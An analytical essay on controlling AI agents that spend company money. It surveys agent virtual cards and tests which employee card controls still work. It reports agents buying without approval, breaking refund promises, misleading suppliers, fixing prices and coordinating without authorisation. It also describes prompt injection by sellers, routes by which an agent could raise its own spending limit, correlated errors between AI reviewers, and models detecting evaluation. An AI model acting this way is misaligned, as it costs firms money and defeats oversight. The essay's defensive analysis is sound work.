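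Carril argues that discretion helps where most officers share their organisation's aims and hurts where many don't, which would explain why studies from different countries disagree. The effect of discretion depends just as much on the quality of the check that officers are allowed to skip. Punjab's reform let them bypass an office that was often slow, while Hungary's let them bypass an auction. An auction does more than a reviewer can because it reveals what other sellers would charge.

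A simple model covers both. Suppose a purchase costs *V*, and reviewing it in advance takes staff time worth *k*. Delays and mistakes by the reviewer add a share *d* to the price, and the review prevents overpayment equal to a share *a*. Letting the buyer decide alone is cheaper when

*k* / *V* + *d* > *a*.

Here are two invented cases, both for a $10,000 furniture order. In each, the review prevents half of the buyer's overpayment.

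| | Slow reviewer, fairly careful buyer | Prompt reviewer, buyer who favours a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the price by delay and error | 8%, or $800 | 1%, or $100 |
| Staff time for the review | $50 | $50 |
| Overpayment without a review | 4%, or $400 | 10%, or $1,000 |
| Overpayment the review prevents | $200 | $500 |
| Cheaper choice | No prior review, by $650 | Prior review, by $350 |

The slow reviewer costs the firm money even though he catches half of what he should. If he worked as quickly as the prompt reviewer, his review would cost $150 and prevent $200 in losses. The firm could therefore also solve the problem by speeding up his review, for example by letting a purchase go ahead if he hasn't replied within two days.

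Like the savings from cards, the savings from strict rules depend on the size of the purchase. Carril estimated that strict rules cost $12,800 per contract. If they prevent an 8% overpayment, the higher of Szucs's estimates, they save money on contracts above $160,000. If they prevent only a 1% overpayment, the break-even value is $1.28 million. On a $10 million contract, they need to prevent an overpayment of just 0.13%. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine estimates from two countries and assume that the paperwork costs the same for every contract.

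A later audit can change the answer by reducing *a*. If a buyer expects someone to examine her purchases next month, she may overpay less, so a prior review would prevent less overpayment. Unlike a prior review, the audit doesn't delay the supplier's payment.

A firm can estimate *d* from its own records by comparing approval dates with the prices its suppliers charged. Estimating *a* is harder, because a buyer who favours a friend won't record it. The firm could let a random half of its buyers order standard goods without prior approval for a year, then compare what the two halves paid.

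## How firms let AI agents spend money today

Some firms already let AI agents order goods without prior approval of each purchase. By late 2026, at least four payment companies offered virtual cards for this purpose. The cards have ordinary limits, but they differ in who controls the settings, when a person has to agree to a purchase, and what record the purchase leaves.

### Four cards for AI agents

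Mercury, a finance platform used mostly by start-ups, launched cards for AI agents in August 2026. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, only a person can create an agent card, and that person sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit in Mercury's app. The agent can then fetch the card's number and security code and enter them at an online checkout. It can't raise the limit, unfreeze the card or create another agent card, and the firm can't switch these restrictions off. The agent can create ordinary virtual cards, but Mercury won't give it their numbers.

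PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* explains that nobody has to approve each purchase. A firm can therefore lose at most roughly the total of its card limits in each period until somebody notices. A firm with three cards, each limited to $500 a week, could lose $1,500 in one week, or $6,000 if nobody checks for four weeks.

Mercury records the amount, merchant and date of each purchase, as it does for any card, and keeps some records of the agent's requests for the card's number. These records don't show why the agent bought, say, a monitor, so a firm that wants to know has to keep its own record of the agent's instructions and steps. The firm is also responsible for how the agent uses the card, and for protecting the card details once the agent has them.

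Ramp, a spend-management company, creates a new card for each purchase an agent makes. Suppose an employee asks her agent, perhaps Claude or ChatGPT, to buy a $300 monitor. The agent picks one of the budgets she can already use, which Ramp calls funds, and requests a card for the merchant and amount. Ramp's *Agent Cards* explains that the card expires after its first authorisation or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. Ramp also blocks some merchant categories for every agent, including casinos, pharmacies and dating services, which one US postmaster charged to his purchasing card.

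The fund's spending limit, merchant rules and approval rules apply to these cards, according to Ramp's *Payments*. The log names both the software and the employee, and a sample entry in Ramp's *Identity* reads "Claude, on behalf of Dana". Ramp is also trying out agents with their own identity, for work that several people share. Each such agent must have an owner, a named employee responsible for it.

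Stripe sells firms tools to build their own controls. A firm can give each agent a separate card and set where the card works and its spending limit. In one of Stripe's examples, a travel agent's card works only at airlines and hotels. The firm can attach the agent's identifier and an order number to the card, which makes it easier to trace a charge to a task. Stripe doesn't require anyone to approve a purchase, though a firm can write a rule that declines a suspicious charge and alerts a human reviewer.

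Corpay, a corporate payments company, announced its Agent Card in July 2026. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* that approved agents can create virtual cards for a particular transaction or purpose, within limits the business has authorised. The Paypers adds that the product covers purchases that no person initiates. Corpay promises "authorization, control, visibility, and security", but neither account explains when a purchase would need a person's approval.

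| | Who sets the limit | When a person must approve | What the provider records | Can the agent raise its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | A person, in the app | When creating the card, not for each purchase | Amount, merchant, date and some requests for the card number | No |
| Ramp | The firm sets the fund's limit; the agent requests each card's amount | When the fund's rules require it | The charge, the agent and the employee it acts for | Apparently, if an administrator connected it with write access |
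| Stripe | The firm | Only if the firm builds in a review | Every charge and refund, plus any labels the firm adds | Only if the firm gives it access to the card's settings |
| Corpay | The firm | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### How an agent could raise its own limit

On Ramp, an agent's ability to change spending limits depends on who connected it. Ramp's *How to increase or reduce funds after they are issued?* explains that administrators can change a limit immediately, while other employees have to request it. An agent has the permissions of the person who connected it, and Ramp says that an agent with "read and write" access can manage cards and limits. An agent that an administrator connected could therefore probably raise its own spending limit, while one that an ordinary employee connected could only request an increase.

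Stripe's guide suggests using an agent to watch a card's budget and adjust the limit. The sample command lowers a monthly limit from $500 to $400, but the same command with a larger number would raise it. A firm should therefore apply segregation of duties to its agents and keep the access key for that command away from the agent that does the buying.

Agents can also connect to Stripe through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI agents to other software. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a person must confirm some actions, such as sending money from the firm's account or refunding a customer, and a request lapses if nobody approves it within 24 hours. The card methods it lists only let an agent read information, but Stripe gives some accounts access to methods for creating cards, so a firm has to check what its own account allows.

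A limit offers much less protection when the agent that spends the money can also change the settings. Anthropic has a directory of services that its Claude models can use. The directory's entry for a virtual card service, *Privacy.com*, lists tools for creating a card, reading its number, unpausing it and changing its spending limit. With all of these switched on, Claude could raise a $300 limit and spend $900.

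### When the agent reports its own approval

Ramp gives agents written instructions for making a purchase. A published copy, *Agentic Purchase*, tells the agent to get the employee's agreement to the fund, merchant, amount and reason before it requests a card. It also tells the agent to stop if anything unexpected happens, and warns that access to a large shared fund isn't permission to use it.

These instructions are sensible, but they work only if the model follows them. The agent writes a short explanation in its request for a card, and the sample explanation begins "User approved". If the agent mistook a vague reply for consent, the record would still show an approval. The old Navy practice of presuming a charge was proper unless the cardholder disclosed a problem had a similar weakness, because it also relied on the delegate for evidence. A fund rule that sends the request to a manager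 is stronger because the manager's answer doesn't pass through the agent.

The instructions also allow the price to rise by about 10% before the agent has to ask again. Suppose the employee approves $300 and the checkout total is $320. The card declines the charge because its limit is the $300 the agent requested. But the agent can request a new card for $320 and complete the purchase without asking her again. On 100 such orders, the firm could pay up to about $3,000 more than its employees had approved.

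After the purchase, the agent writes the memo, fills in the accounting codes and uploads a receipt, which may be its own screenshot of the confirmation page. The approving official has a complete file, but the agent supplied nearly everything except the bank's record of the charge.

Ramp is also testing a way for agents to pay from a separate wallet. It promises that agents using its cards inherit the employee's approval chain, so no transaction bypasses existing controls, but it warns in its payments guide that card and fund controls don't necessarily apply to the wallet. A firm that uses both would need to limit how much money it puts in the wallet.

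### What the vendors claim

Mercury says that more than 300,000 entrepreneurs use its platform, and PYMNTS cites Ramp data from 50,000 businesses. Neither number shows how many firms have given an agent a card. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, says customers were already giving its ordinary virtual cards to agents before the launch, which is plausible, but he didn't say how many customers did so.

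Ramp also says firms using its agents for expense management had 62% fewer out-of-policy purchases over two years, and that its software screens transactions with 99% accuracy. These agents review spending, so the figures aren't evidence about agents that buy. If bad purchases are rare, software that approved everything would also be about as accurate.

Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* claims that card controls prevent an agent from running up a six-figure cloud computing bill overnight. A card limit can stop the payment, but cloud providers usually charge after the customer has used the service, so the firm may still owe the money. Ramp's agent cards don't yet support subscriptions or this kind of metered billing. To prevent the debt, the firm has to limit what the agent can use in the firm's cloud account.

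### Three causes of bad spending

Suppose a firm asks an agent to buy one $300 monitor and receives a bill for $900. The agent might have bought three monitors for any of these reasons.

| Cause | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent misread a box on the order form and ordered three |
| Manipulation | The seller's page contained hidden text telling buying agents to order three |
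| Overreach | The agent worked out that two colleagues also had old monitors and ordered for them as well |

Overreach here means pursuing a goal beyond what the firm authorised. All three cases produce the same line on the card statement and the same genuine receipt. To tell them apart, someone needs the agent's instructions, the pages it processed and a record of its steps. The firm needs to know which case it has because a clearer order form won't stop a dishonest seller, and an agent that orders too much can still do so from an honest seller after the dishonest one is blocked.

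### Mistakes in running a small business

The best-known test of an AI agent with real money is Project Vend. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, researched products online, chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging service. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit and not to order far more than the shop could hold. They included a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

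Claudius lost money. It sold goods below cost, gave discounts to people who asked for them, and was talked into stocking tungsten cubes by Anthropic's staff, according to The Decoder. Some of these losses came from friendly manipulation, and others from errors of business judgement, such as setting a price without checking what the item had cost. A limit on each order would have reduced the amount at risk but would not have corrected the prices.

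In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It had better tools, including software for tracking customers, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models. It gave much of the credit to routine procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

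In the second phase, Anthropic also added a second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and rule on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Seymour Cash approved these requests about eight times as often as it refused them, and it allowed more refunds and store credits, which also cost money. Anthropic suspected that the business had become profitable despite its chief executive.

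A reviewer who approves eight in nine requests isn't necessarily careless, since most of them might deserve approval. But in this case the shop's main weakness was generosity, and its supervisor, another Claude model, had much the same weakness. Separating duties helps less when both parties are likely to make the same mistake.

Anthropic has since replaced all of these models, and its current Sonnet model is 5.5. Andon Labs has moved on to a larger shop, a boutique it opened in San Francisco in April 2026. An agent called Luna runs the boutique, which had a starting budget of $100,000.

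Controlled experiments are hard to run in real shops because customers and products change from week to week. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs first published in February 2025, gives each model the same simulated vending business. A model starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it.

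Some runs went very badly, which the average does not show. In one, the model wrongly concluded that its business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. A firm that had checked only the first few weeks would probably have thought the agent reliable.

Scores then rose quickly. The second version covers a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Google and Anthropic now have newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, so the failures of 2025 are weak evidence of how often a current agent would make the same errors.

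### Manipulation by customers and sellers

The Wall Street Journal installed a version of Claudius in its newsroom in late 2025, and its staff did their best to mislead it. They persuaded it to give away almost everything. Mia Sato reports for The Verge that it also ordered a PlayStation 5 and live betta fish, and tried to order stun guns. This was a stress test, so it doesn't show how often an agent would do such things when nobody was trying to trick it. The Decoder concluded that in the second phase at Anthropic's own offices, the shop made a profit but people could still manipulate the agent.

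A purchasing agent faces more risk from sellers, who gain directly from changing its choice. Microsoft researchers studied this risk in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they released in November 2025. AI agents acting for 100 customers looked for restaurants and home repairs among 300 businesses, which also used AI agents. The researchers knew what each customer wanted and was willing to pay, so they could measure how good each purchase was.

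Some businesses in the simulation used false credentials, invented reviews or planted instructions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were so vulnerable to planted instructions that they sent all their payments to the dishonest business. A firm would therefore learn little about its own agent from an average across models. OpenAI's current flagship is GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has replaced Sonnet 4 several times, so a firm would need a new test.

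The customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Microsoft estimated that answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A seller could benefit from this without lying, and an auditor who looked only at the chosen offer would have seen a genuine product at the agreed price.

Listing order can have a similar effect. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, so they could measure the effect of position separately from that of quality. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured some positions on the page, though not the same ones. The models tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to prefer those the shop had endorsed.

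The researchers then let a seller's own AI agent rewrite its product description. Sometimes a small change in wording greatly increased the product's share of sales, even though the product and its price stayed the same. Honest advertising influences people this way too. But if thousands of firms use the same model, wording that works on one of them will work on them all.

An attacker can plant instructions in anything the agent reads, including an email or a supplier's invoice. Because of this risk, known as prompt injection, Stripe advises firms to review an agent's actions before they run and to be careful about connecting Stripe's payment tools to other services. If an agent can both read strangers' emails and pay with a card, an attacker could use an email to make it spend the firm's money.

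### Purchases nobody authorised

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen without his approval and had them sent to his house, for $31.43 including delivery, fees and a tip. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before buying anything, and it acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

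No seller seems to have tricked Operator. It may have made a mistake by misreading "find" as "buy", or it may have overreached by completing a task that Fowler had only begun. Either way, the instruction to ask first didn't work as a control. OpenAI merged Operator into a newer product, ChatGPT agent, later that year.

Public reports of unwanted purchases by AI agents still seem to be rare, and the best-known ones involve small sums or deliberate tests. This is weak evidence that such purchases rarely happen, because a firm has little reason to publicise a $300 mistake, and a charge that an agent makes on an employee's card may look like the employee's own.

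More capable agents won't necessarily overreach less. They should misread fewer order forms, but they can also find more ways around obstacles, including spending rules.

In the Vending-Bench runs that earned it high scores, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and didn't send it, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it agreed on prices with its rivals. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it arguably stayed within its instructions. A human manager with the same target would probably have assumed that fraud and price-fixing were still forbidden, but a firm would be unwise to leave that unstated with an agent. The firm's card records would show only that the agent was buying stock unusually cheaply.

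## Which card controls work on AI agents

Firms designed card controls for employees, and each control relies on something that is usually true of people. For example, a reprimand deters misuse because most employees want to keep their jobs. An AI agent may lack the trait that makes a control work.

| Control | What it relies on in an employee | Does an AI agent share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | She buys slowly enough for someone to notice a problem | Often not, though the bank still enforces the limit |
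| Ban on split purchases | She knows that she is dividing one purchase | Not necessarily |
| Segregation of duties | Her colleagues make different mistakes | Less so, if the other agents run on similar models |
| Approval | She makes few enough purchases for a reviewer to consider each one | Only if the firm keeps the volume down |
| Monitoring | She leaves records and can explain them | It leaves more records, but its explanations may be wrong |
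| Penalties | She wants to keep her money, job and reputation | Apparently not |
| Travel allowances | She can keep what she doesn't spend | No |
| Tips | Colleagues notice what she does and may report it | Rarely |

### Limits and the speed of spending

A spending limit binds an AI agent as firmly as it binds a person, because the bank refuses the charge in either case. But organisations set their limits for people, who need time to shop. What a limit really allows depends on exposure, the amount a delegate can spend before somebody notices a problem:

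exposure = *a* × *c* × *t*,

where *a* is the amount per charge, *c* is the number of charges per day, and *t* is the number of days until detection.

Suppose an employee can charge $500 at a time, with no cycle limit. She makes at most two purchases a day, and her supervisor reviews them after 20 working days. The firm's exposure is $500 × 2 × 20, or $20,000. A faulty AI agent with the same card might repeat a $500 charge every minute, or 1,440 times a day. If somebody catches the fault after one day, the firm's exposure is $720,000. To limit exposure to $20,000, the firm would have to catch the fault within 40 minutes.

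Few shops would accept an order every minute, so this is close to a worst case. Still, a single-transaction limit by itself does little to contain losses when the delegate is fast. A cumulative limit contains them much better. With a limit of $500 a day, the same fault costs $500 a day until someone stops it.

A cap on the number of charges, which federal cards already offer, also helps. An agent that repeats a $2 charge would need 250 charges to reach a $500 limit, but a daily cap of ten charges would stop it at $20. Stripe suggests flagging an unusual number of attempts in a short time, which would expose the fault even if every charge were small.

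Speed also makes small flaws in cumulative limits more expensive. Stripe's daily limits reset at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York, so an agent with a $500 daily limit could spend $500 just before the reset and another $500 just after it. The 30-second lag in Stripe's running totals rarely matters when a person is shopping, but software that sent one $500 request a second could in theory get $15,000 approved in that time. A firm can avoid this problem by keeping its own running total or by giving the agent a card that works only once.

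A firm can also run many copies of an agent at once. If 100 copies each have a $500 daily limit, together they can spend $50,000 a day. At Stripe, a cardholder's limit covers all of that person's cards, so a firm could cap the agents' combined spending by issuing their cards under one cardholder.

### One purchase made by several agents

An employee who pays for $12,000 of desks in two charges of $6,000 usually knows that she is avoiding a $10,000 limit. An AI agent might make the same two charges because a single $12,000 charge failed and it tried something else. The firm would have trouble establishing what the agent intended, but it doesn't need to, because the federal rule on the "aggregate amount" treats the desks as a $12,000 purchase whatever the buyer intended.

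Several agents can also split a purchase when none of them has a record of the whole. Say an agent that manages offices asks three others to furnish a meeting room. They order $4,000 of tables, $4,500 of chairs and $3,500 of cupboards. Each order is under the firm's $10,000 limit, but the total is $12,000. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of weakness a "task verification gap". The firm checks each agent's work, but nobody compares the combined result with the original request.

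To close the gap, the firm can give each requirement a number and attach that number to every card and order. Its own authorisation rule could then work like this:

```
on a request for (amount, requirement number):

    if the number is missing or unknown           -> decline
    if amount + total already approved
         under this number > amount authorised    -> decline

    approve
```

The spending total for each requirement has to cover every agent and every card. A person or a separate purchasing system has to issue the requirement numbers, because an agent that could create its own could start a new total whenever it reached the limit. The firm still has to decide what counts as one requirement, which was already hard when people did the buying.

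AI agents that can start other agents need a further rule. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that under the common law, a human agent can generally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that a subagent shouldn't receive more authority than the agent that appointed it.

That second rule isn't strict enough for money. If an agent with a $1,000 budget lets each of three subagents spend $1,000, no subagent has more authority than the first agent had, but together they can spend $3,000. The subagents' budgets have to come out of the first agent's budget and add up to no more than $1,000.

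### When the buyer and the reviewer share a model

Segregation of duties works partly because two people seldom make the same mistake about the same purchase. If one copy of a model buys and another reviews, both may misread the same order form. Hidden text on a seller's page that steers the buyer may also steer the reviewer.

Models from different companies are less independent than you might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 cases in which each model chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors did not help predict another's, and 1 would mean that the models always erred together.

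If two reviewers are each wrong a share *e* of the time, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they are both wrong in a share of cases equal to

*e*² + *ρ* × *e* × (1 − *e*).

If *e* is 8%, both would be wrong in 64 of 10,000 cases with no correlation, and in about 476 with a correlation of 0.56.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem. By a standard approximation, *n* reviewers carry as much independent information as

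*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

fully independent ones. For the three models, that comes to 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent reviewers. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 earlier models and found the same pattern. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. More accurate models should make fewer mistakes as reviewers, but a second model may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that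 remain.

These experiments show that a firm should measure how often its reviewing model misses the buying model's errors, instead of assuming that the two models judge independently. None of the experiments involved approving purchases, so the firm can't assume that the same figures apply to its orders.

Mixing very different models makes their errors more independent but can lower the quality of the panel's members. Hossain and colleagues found that errors by leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent reviewers to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90% to 91.5%, because the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.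 Hossain and colleagues recommend using examples with known answers to test different ways of combining the votes. A firm could use old purchases that a person has investigated.

Giving the reviewer different evidence is probably more useful than giving it a different model. If the reviewer receives the employee's original request, the merchant's confirmation and a list of usual prices, it doesn't need to process the seller's web page. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass information to one another in fixed fields instead of free text. Fixed fields make missing details easier to spot and should leave less room for a planted instruction.

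Once the item, quantity and price are in separate fields, ordinary software can do much of the checking without a language model. For example, it can detect that a request for one monitor at up to $300 doesn't match an order for three at $900. This is a form of three-way match, and it suits AI agents well as long as the agent that buys can't write or edit the records used to check its orders. For physical goods, a person can also open the box and count the monitors. For a software subscription, the firm would need the supplier's usage data or confirmation from the employee who asked for it.

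Agents with separate duties may also work together when they shouldn't. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many AI agents had coordinated without authorisation. A firm should therefore restrict which agents can exchange messages, as well as which can approve payments. Job rotation between copies of the same model doesn't bring in a new reviewer, so the firm would have to rotate in a different model or a person.

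### Approving each purchase or approving a budget

A human reviewer doesn't share a model's blind spots but can't keep up with it. The Defense Department allows each approving official at most seven cardholders, a limit meant for human cardholders. If seven AI agents each made 200 purchases a day, reviewing all 1,400 at one minute each would take more than 23 hours.

People may also become less careful as they review more. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed computer code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of it in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same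 projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, but Yu and colleagues couldn't measure its quality directly. A firm could test its own reviewers by slipping in a few deliberately bad purchase requests each month. If reviewers approve more of those over time, they are paying less attention.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents that work with files. In 80 of the reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make the effect of the action clear. Because these were reports of problems, they don't show how many users do this. The same thing could easily happen with purchases. A busy manager who sees only "Approve order 8821?" has little basis for a decision.

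*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have both told the US government's standards body that approval fatigue is a core weakness of human oversight. Microsoft argued that people should review only actions with larger consequences or more uncertainty. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit tired reviewers, for example with summaries that make a harmful action look routine.

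A firm can have a person approve each purchase an agent makes, or it can approve a budget in advance. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a product for each method. Its Link wallet gives an agent a one-time card only after a person approves the purchase, while its card-issuing service lets a firm set permissions for each card beforehand.

Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a day at $20 each, and a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour.

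| | Approve each purchase | Approve a daily budget |
|---|---|---|
| Work before payment | 200 reviews of 1 minute, $200 | One review of 5 minutes, $5 |
| Work after payment | None | 10 sampled purchases, 5 minutes each, $50 |
| Total cost | $200 | $55 |
| Share of the $4,000 spent | 5% | 1.4% |

Approving each purchase is worthwhile only if it prevents at least $145 a day more in losses than the budget and the sample do. That is 3.6% of spending, which seems a lot to expect from one-minute reviews. A ten-minute review of a single $4,000 server, by contrast, costs only 0.25% of the price.

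A budget caps an agent's total spending but doesn't make the purchases sensible, so it should also list what the agent may buy and from whom. A person should still review certain purchases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues for tighter control over tasks that nobody can reverse. A firm can usually return a $300 monitor but may not be able to return a $300 gift card, so the gift card deserves a review. A first order from an unfamiliar seller is another good candidate for review.

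Even a careful reviewer can approve only what the agent presents. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an older distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. If an agent offers a manager three monitors from the same shop, she has the formal authority, but the agent has already chosen the shop. A list of usual prices from another source would give her back some real authority.

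*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests protecting the quality of review by rotating reviewers between tasks, dropping targets for the number of approvals, and barring anyone who benefits from a purchase from approving it. The last is ordinary segregation of duties. For example, an employee could not approve an agent's order for that employee's new monitor.

### What an agent's log can show

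AI agents improve monitoring more than any other card control. An employee's purchase leaves a receipt and a line on a statement. An agent can also leave a copy of its instructions and a record of every page it processed and every button it pressed. Keeping these records doesn't raise the concerns about privacy and trust that recording an employee's screen all day would.

The log is good evidence of what the agent did but weaker evidence of why. PYMNTS points out that a firm can ask a human cardholder about an unusual charge. The firm can also ask an AI agent, but the answer may be a plausible account that the model composes afterwards. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar note in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that such explanations are typically produced after the fact, and that the person or software in charge often can't inspect the reasoning behind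 them. People also invent reasons for their actions, but a supervisor can check an employee's story with colleagues who were there.

A firm can test why an agent made a purchase by repeating the task many times with one detail changed, which it can't do with an employee. If an agent ordered three monitors from a page with hidden text, the firm could give it the same task 50 times with the text and 50 times without it, on a copy of the page that doesn't take real orders. If the agent orders three monitors in 40 of the runs with the text and only one of the runs without it, the text almost certainly caused the original order.

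A firm has to store the log where the agent can't alter it. When several agents share a task, each may have only part of the record, so every entry also needs the requirement number. An agent that makes 200 purchases a day and processes 50 pages for each produces 10,000 pages of log a day. Nobody will read that much, so the firm has to search the log with software or read a sample. Kolt warns that AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

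Statistical tests also need a new basis for comparison. An auditor can spot an employee who overpays by comparing her with her colleagues. But if 100 copies of one model all tend to buy from the same expensive shop, each copy looks normal beside the other 99. Prices from outside the firm, or purchases by people and by other models, would make a better comparison.

### What can replace penalties

The deterrence condition, *p* × *q* × *L* > *g*, assumes a delegate with something to gain and something to lose. An AI agent that orders three monitors instead of one doesn't keep the extra two for itself, and it has no salary to lose. Kolt argues that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, and that they often fail because they lack competence, which threats wouldn't fix. An agent built to value its own money could be worse, because it would have a reason to put its own interests before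 the firm's.

Experiments give this argument some support. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that promising AI models tips or threatening them had no meaningful effect on their scores in difficult academic tests. But those tests measured ability, so they don't show whether a threat would make an agent obey a spending rule.

Models respond to incentives in economic games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played both employers and workers. The employers preferred contracts with enforceable incentives over arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought the players' behavior closer to the predictions of economic theory. A model trained on human writing may be reproducing the way people react to a bonus, which is a much less dependable basis for control than an employee's need for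 income.

Detection is still useful without deterrence, because a firm that finds a fault can stop it from happening again. The quickest response is to revoke the agent's card and its access to the firm's systems. Kolt notes that this may be expensive if the firm has come to depend on the agent, and the firm may also have to stop any subagents. Other copies with the same model and instructions probably have the same fault, so the firm should suspend them all until it knows the cause. It can then fix every copy with one correction, whereas counselling one employee doesn't teach her colleagues anything.

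Retraining a model is the closest equivalent to teaching an employee a lesson, but a firm that rents its model usually has to leave that to the developer. The firm can instead rewrite the agent's instructions, take away a tool or switch to another model. It can then rerun the task that went wrong, and a few hundred others, before it gives the agent its card back.

The same kind of testing can help a firm choose an agent. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this screening, the economists' term for a principal's efforts to learn about an agent. A firm can have software complete 1,000 practice purchases before deploying it, which no job applicant would do before starting work. However, the results apply only to the version tested. Tomašev and colleagues also cite research in which models could detect that they were being evaluated, so an agent might behave better in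 the test than it does with a real card.

Liability places the incentive on people and companies that care about money, rather than on the agent. The firm already has a strong incentive, because a seller can probably hold it to a purchase that its agent appeared to have authority to make. The developer has less reason to care unless a contract or a court makes it share the loss. Suppose a fault costs customers $1 million a year, and the developer could fix it for $200,000. If the developer bears none of the loss, it gains nothing from the repair except any benefit to its reputation. If it bears 30%, the repair avoids $300,000 a year in losses for the developer. Customers would still bear 70% of any loss, so they have good reason to keep their card limits low.

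The developer or reseller may also gain from the agent's failings. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that a provider paid by the amount of computing an agent uses has a reason to let it use too much, or to switch to a cheaper model without telling the customer. A firm should therefore find out who earns more when its agent spends more.

### Allowances and tips

An AI agent that books trips has no use for the unspent part of a fixed allowance, so the allowance works only as a cap. The agent also has no personal reason to spend up to the cap, although an instruction such as "budget $200 a night" might lead it to look for $200 rooms.

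The firm could instead ask the agent for the cheapest room that meets certain requirements, such as a maximum distance from the meeting. If the requirements are poorly chosen, the agent may book a noisy motel an hour away. The employee who sleeps in the room still has her own interests, so offering her part of the saving gives her a reason to tell the agent that a plainer hotel will do.

Tips exposed more frauds in ACFE's survey than any other method, but they have no obvious substitute when an AI agent does the buying. An agent that buys from an overpriced supplier doesn't live beyond its means or boast to colleagues, as a human fraudster might. Reid and colleagues note that agents tend to assume requests from other agents are authorised, so other agents that handle the order may not object. A firm could instruct its agents to report anything suspicious, but it would also get false reports.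 In a simulated business, for example, a model tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI.

People at either end of the purchase can still question it. An employee who receives three monitors may ask why, and an honest supplier may query a strange order. The firm can make supplier queries more likely by naming a contact person on every order. If software also receives the goods and answers the supplier's email, the firm loses these checks too.

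### Whether the comparison with employees misleads

Card programmes may have worked mainly because cardholders were honest and had common sense. The formal controls often failed in GAO's random samples, yet those samples contained almost no proven theft. An employee buying a monitor knows without a written rule that she shouldn't order 40 or lie to the shop. If such restraint prevented most misuse, the same limits and reviews could work far less well with AI agents, and decades of audits would not have revealed it.

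Kolt's point about competence leads the same way, because many card controls aim to stop people from doing what they know is wrong.

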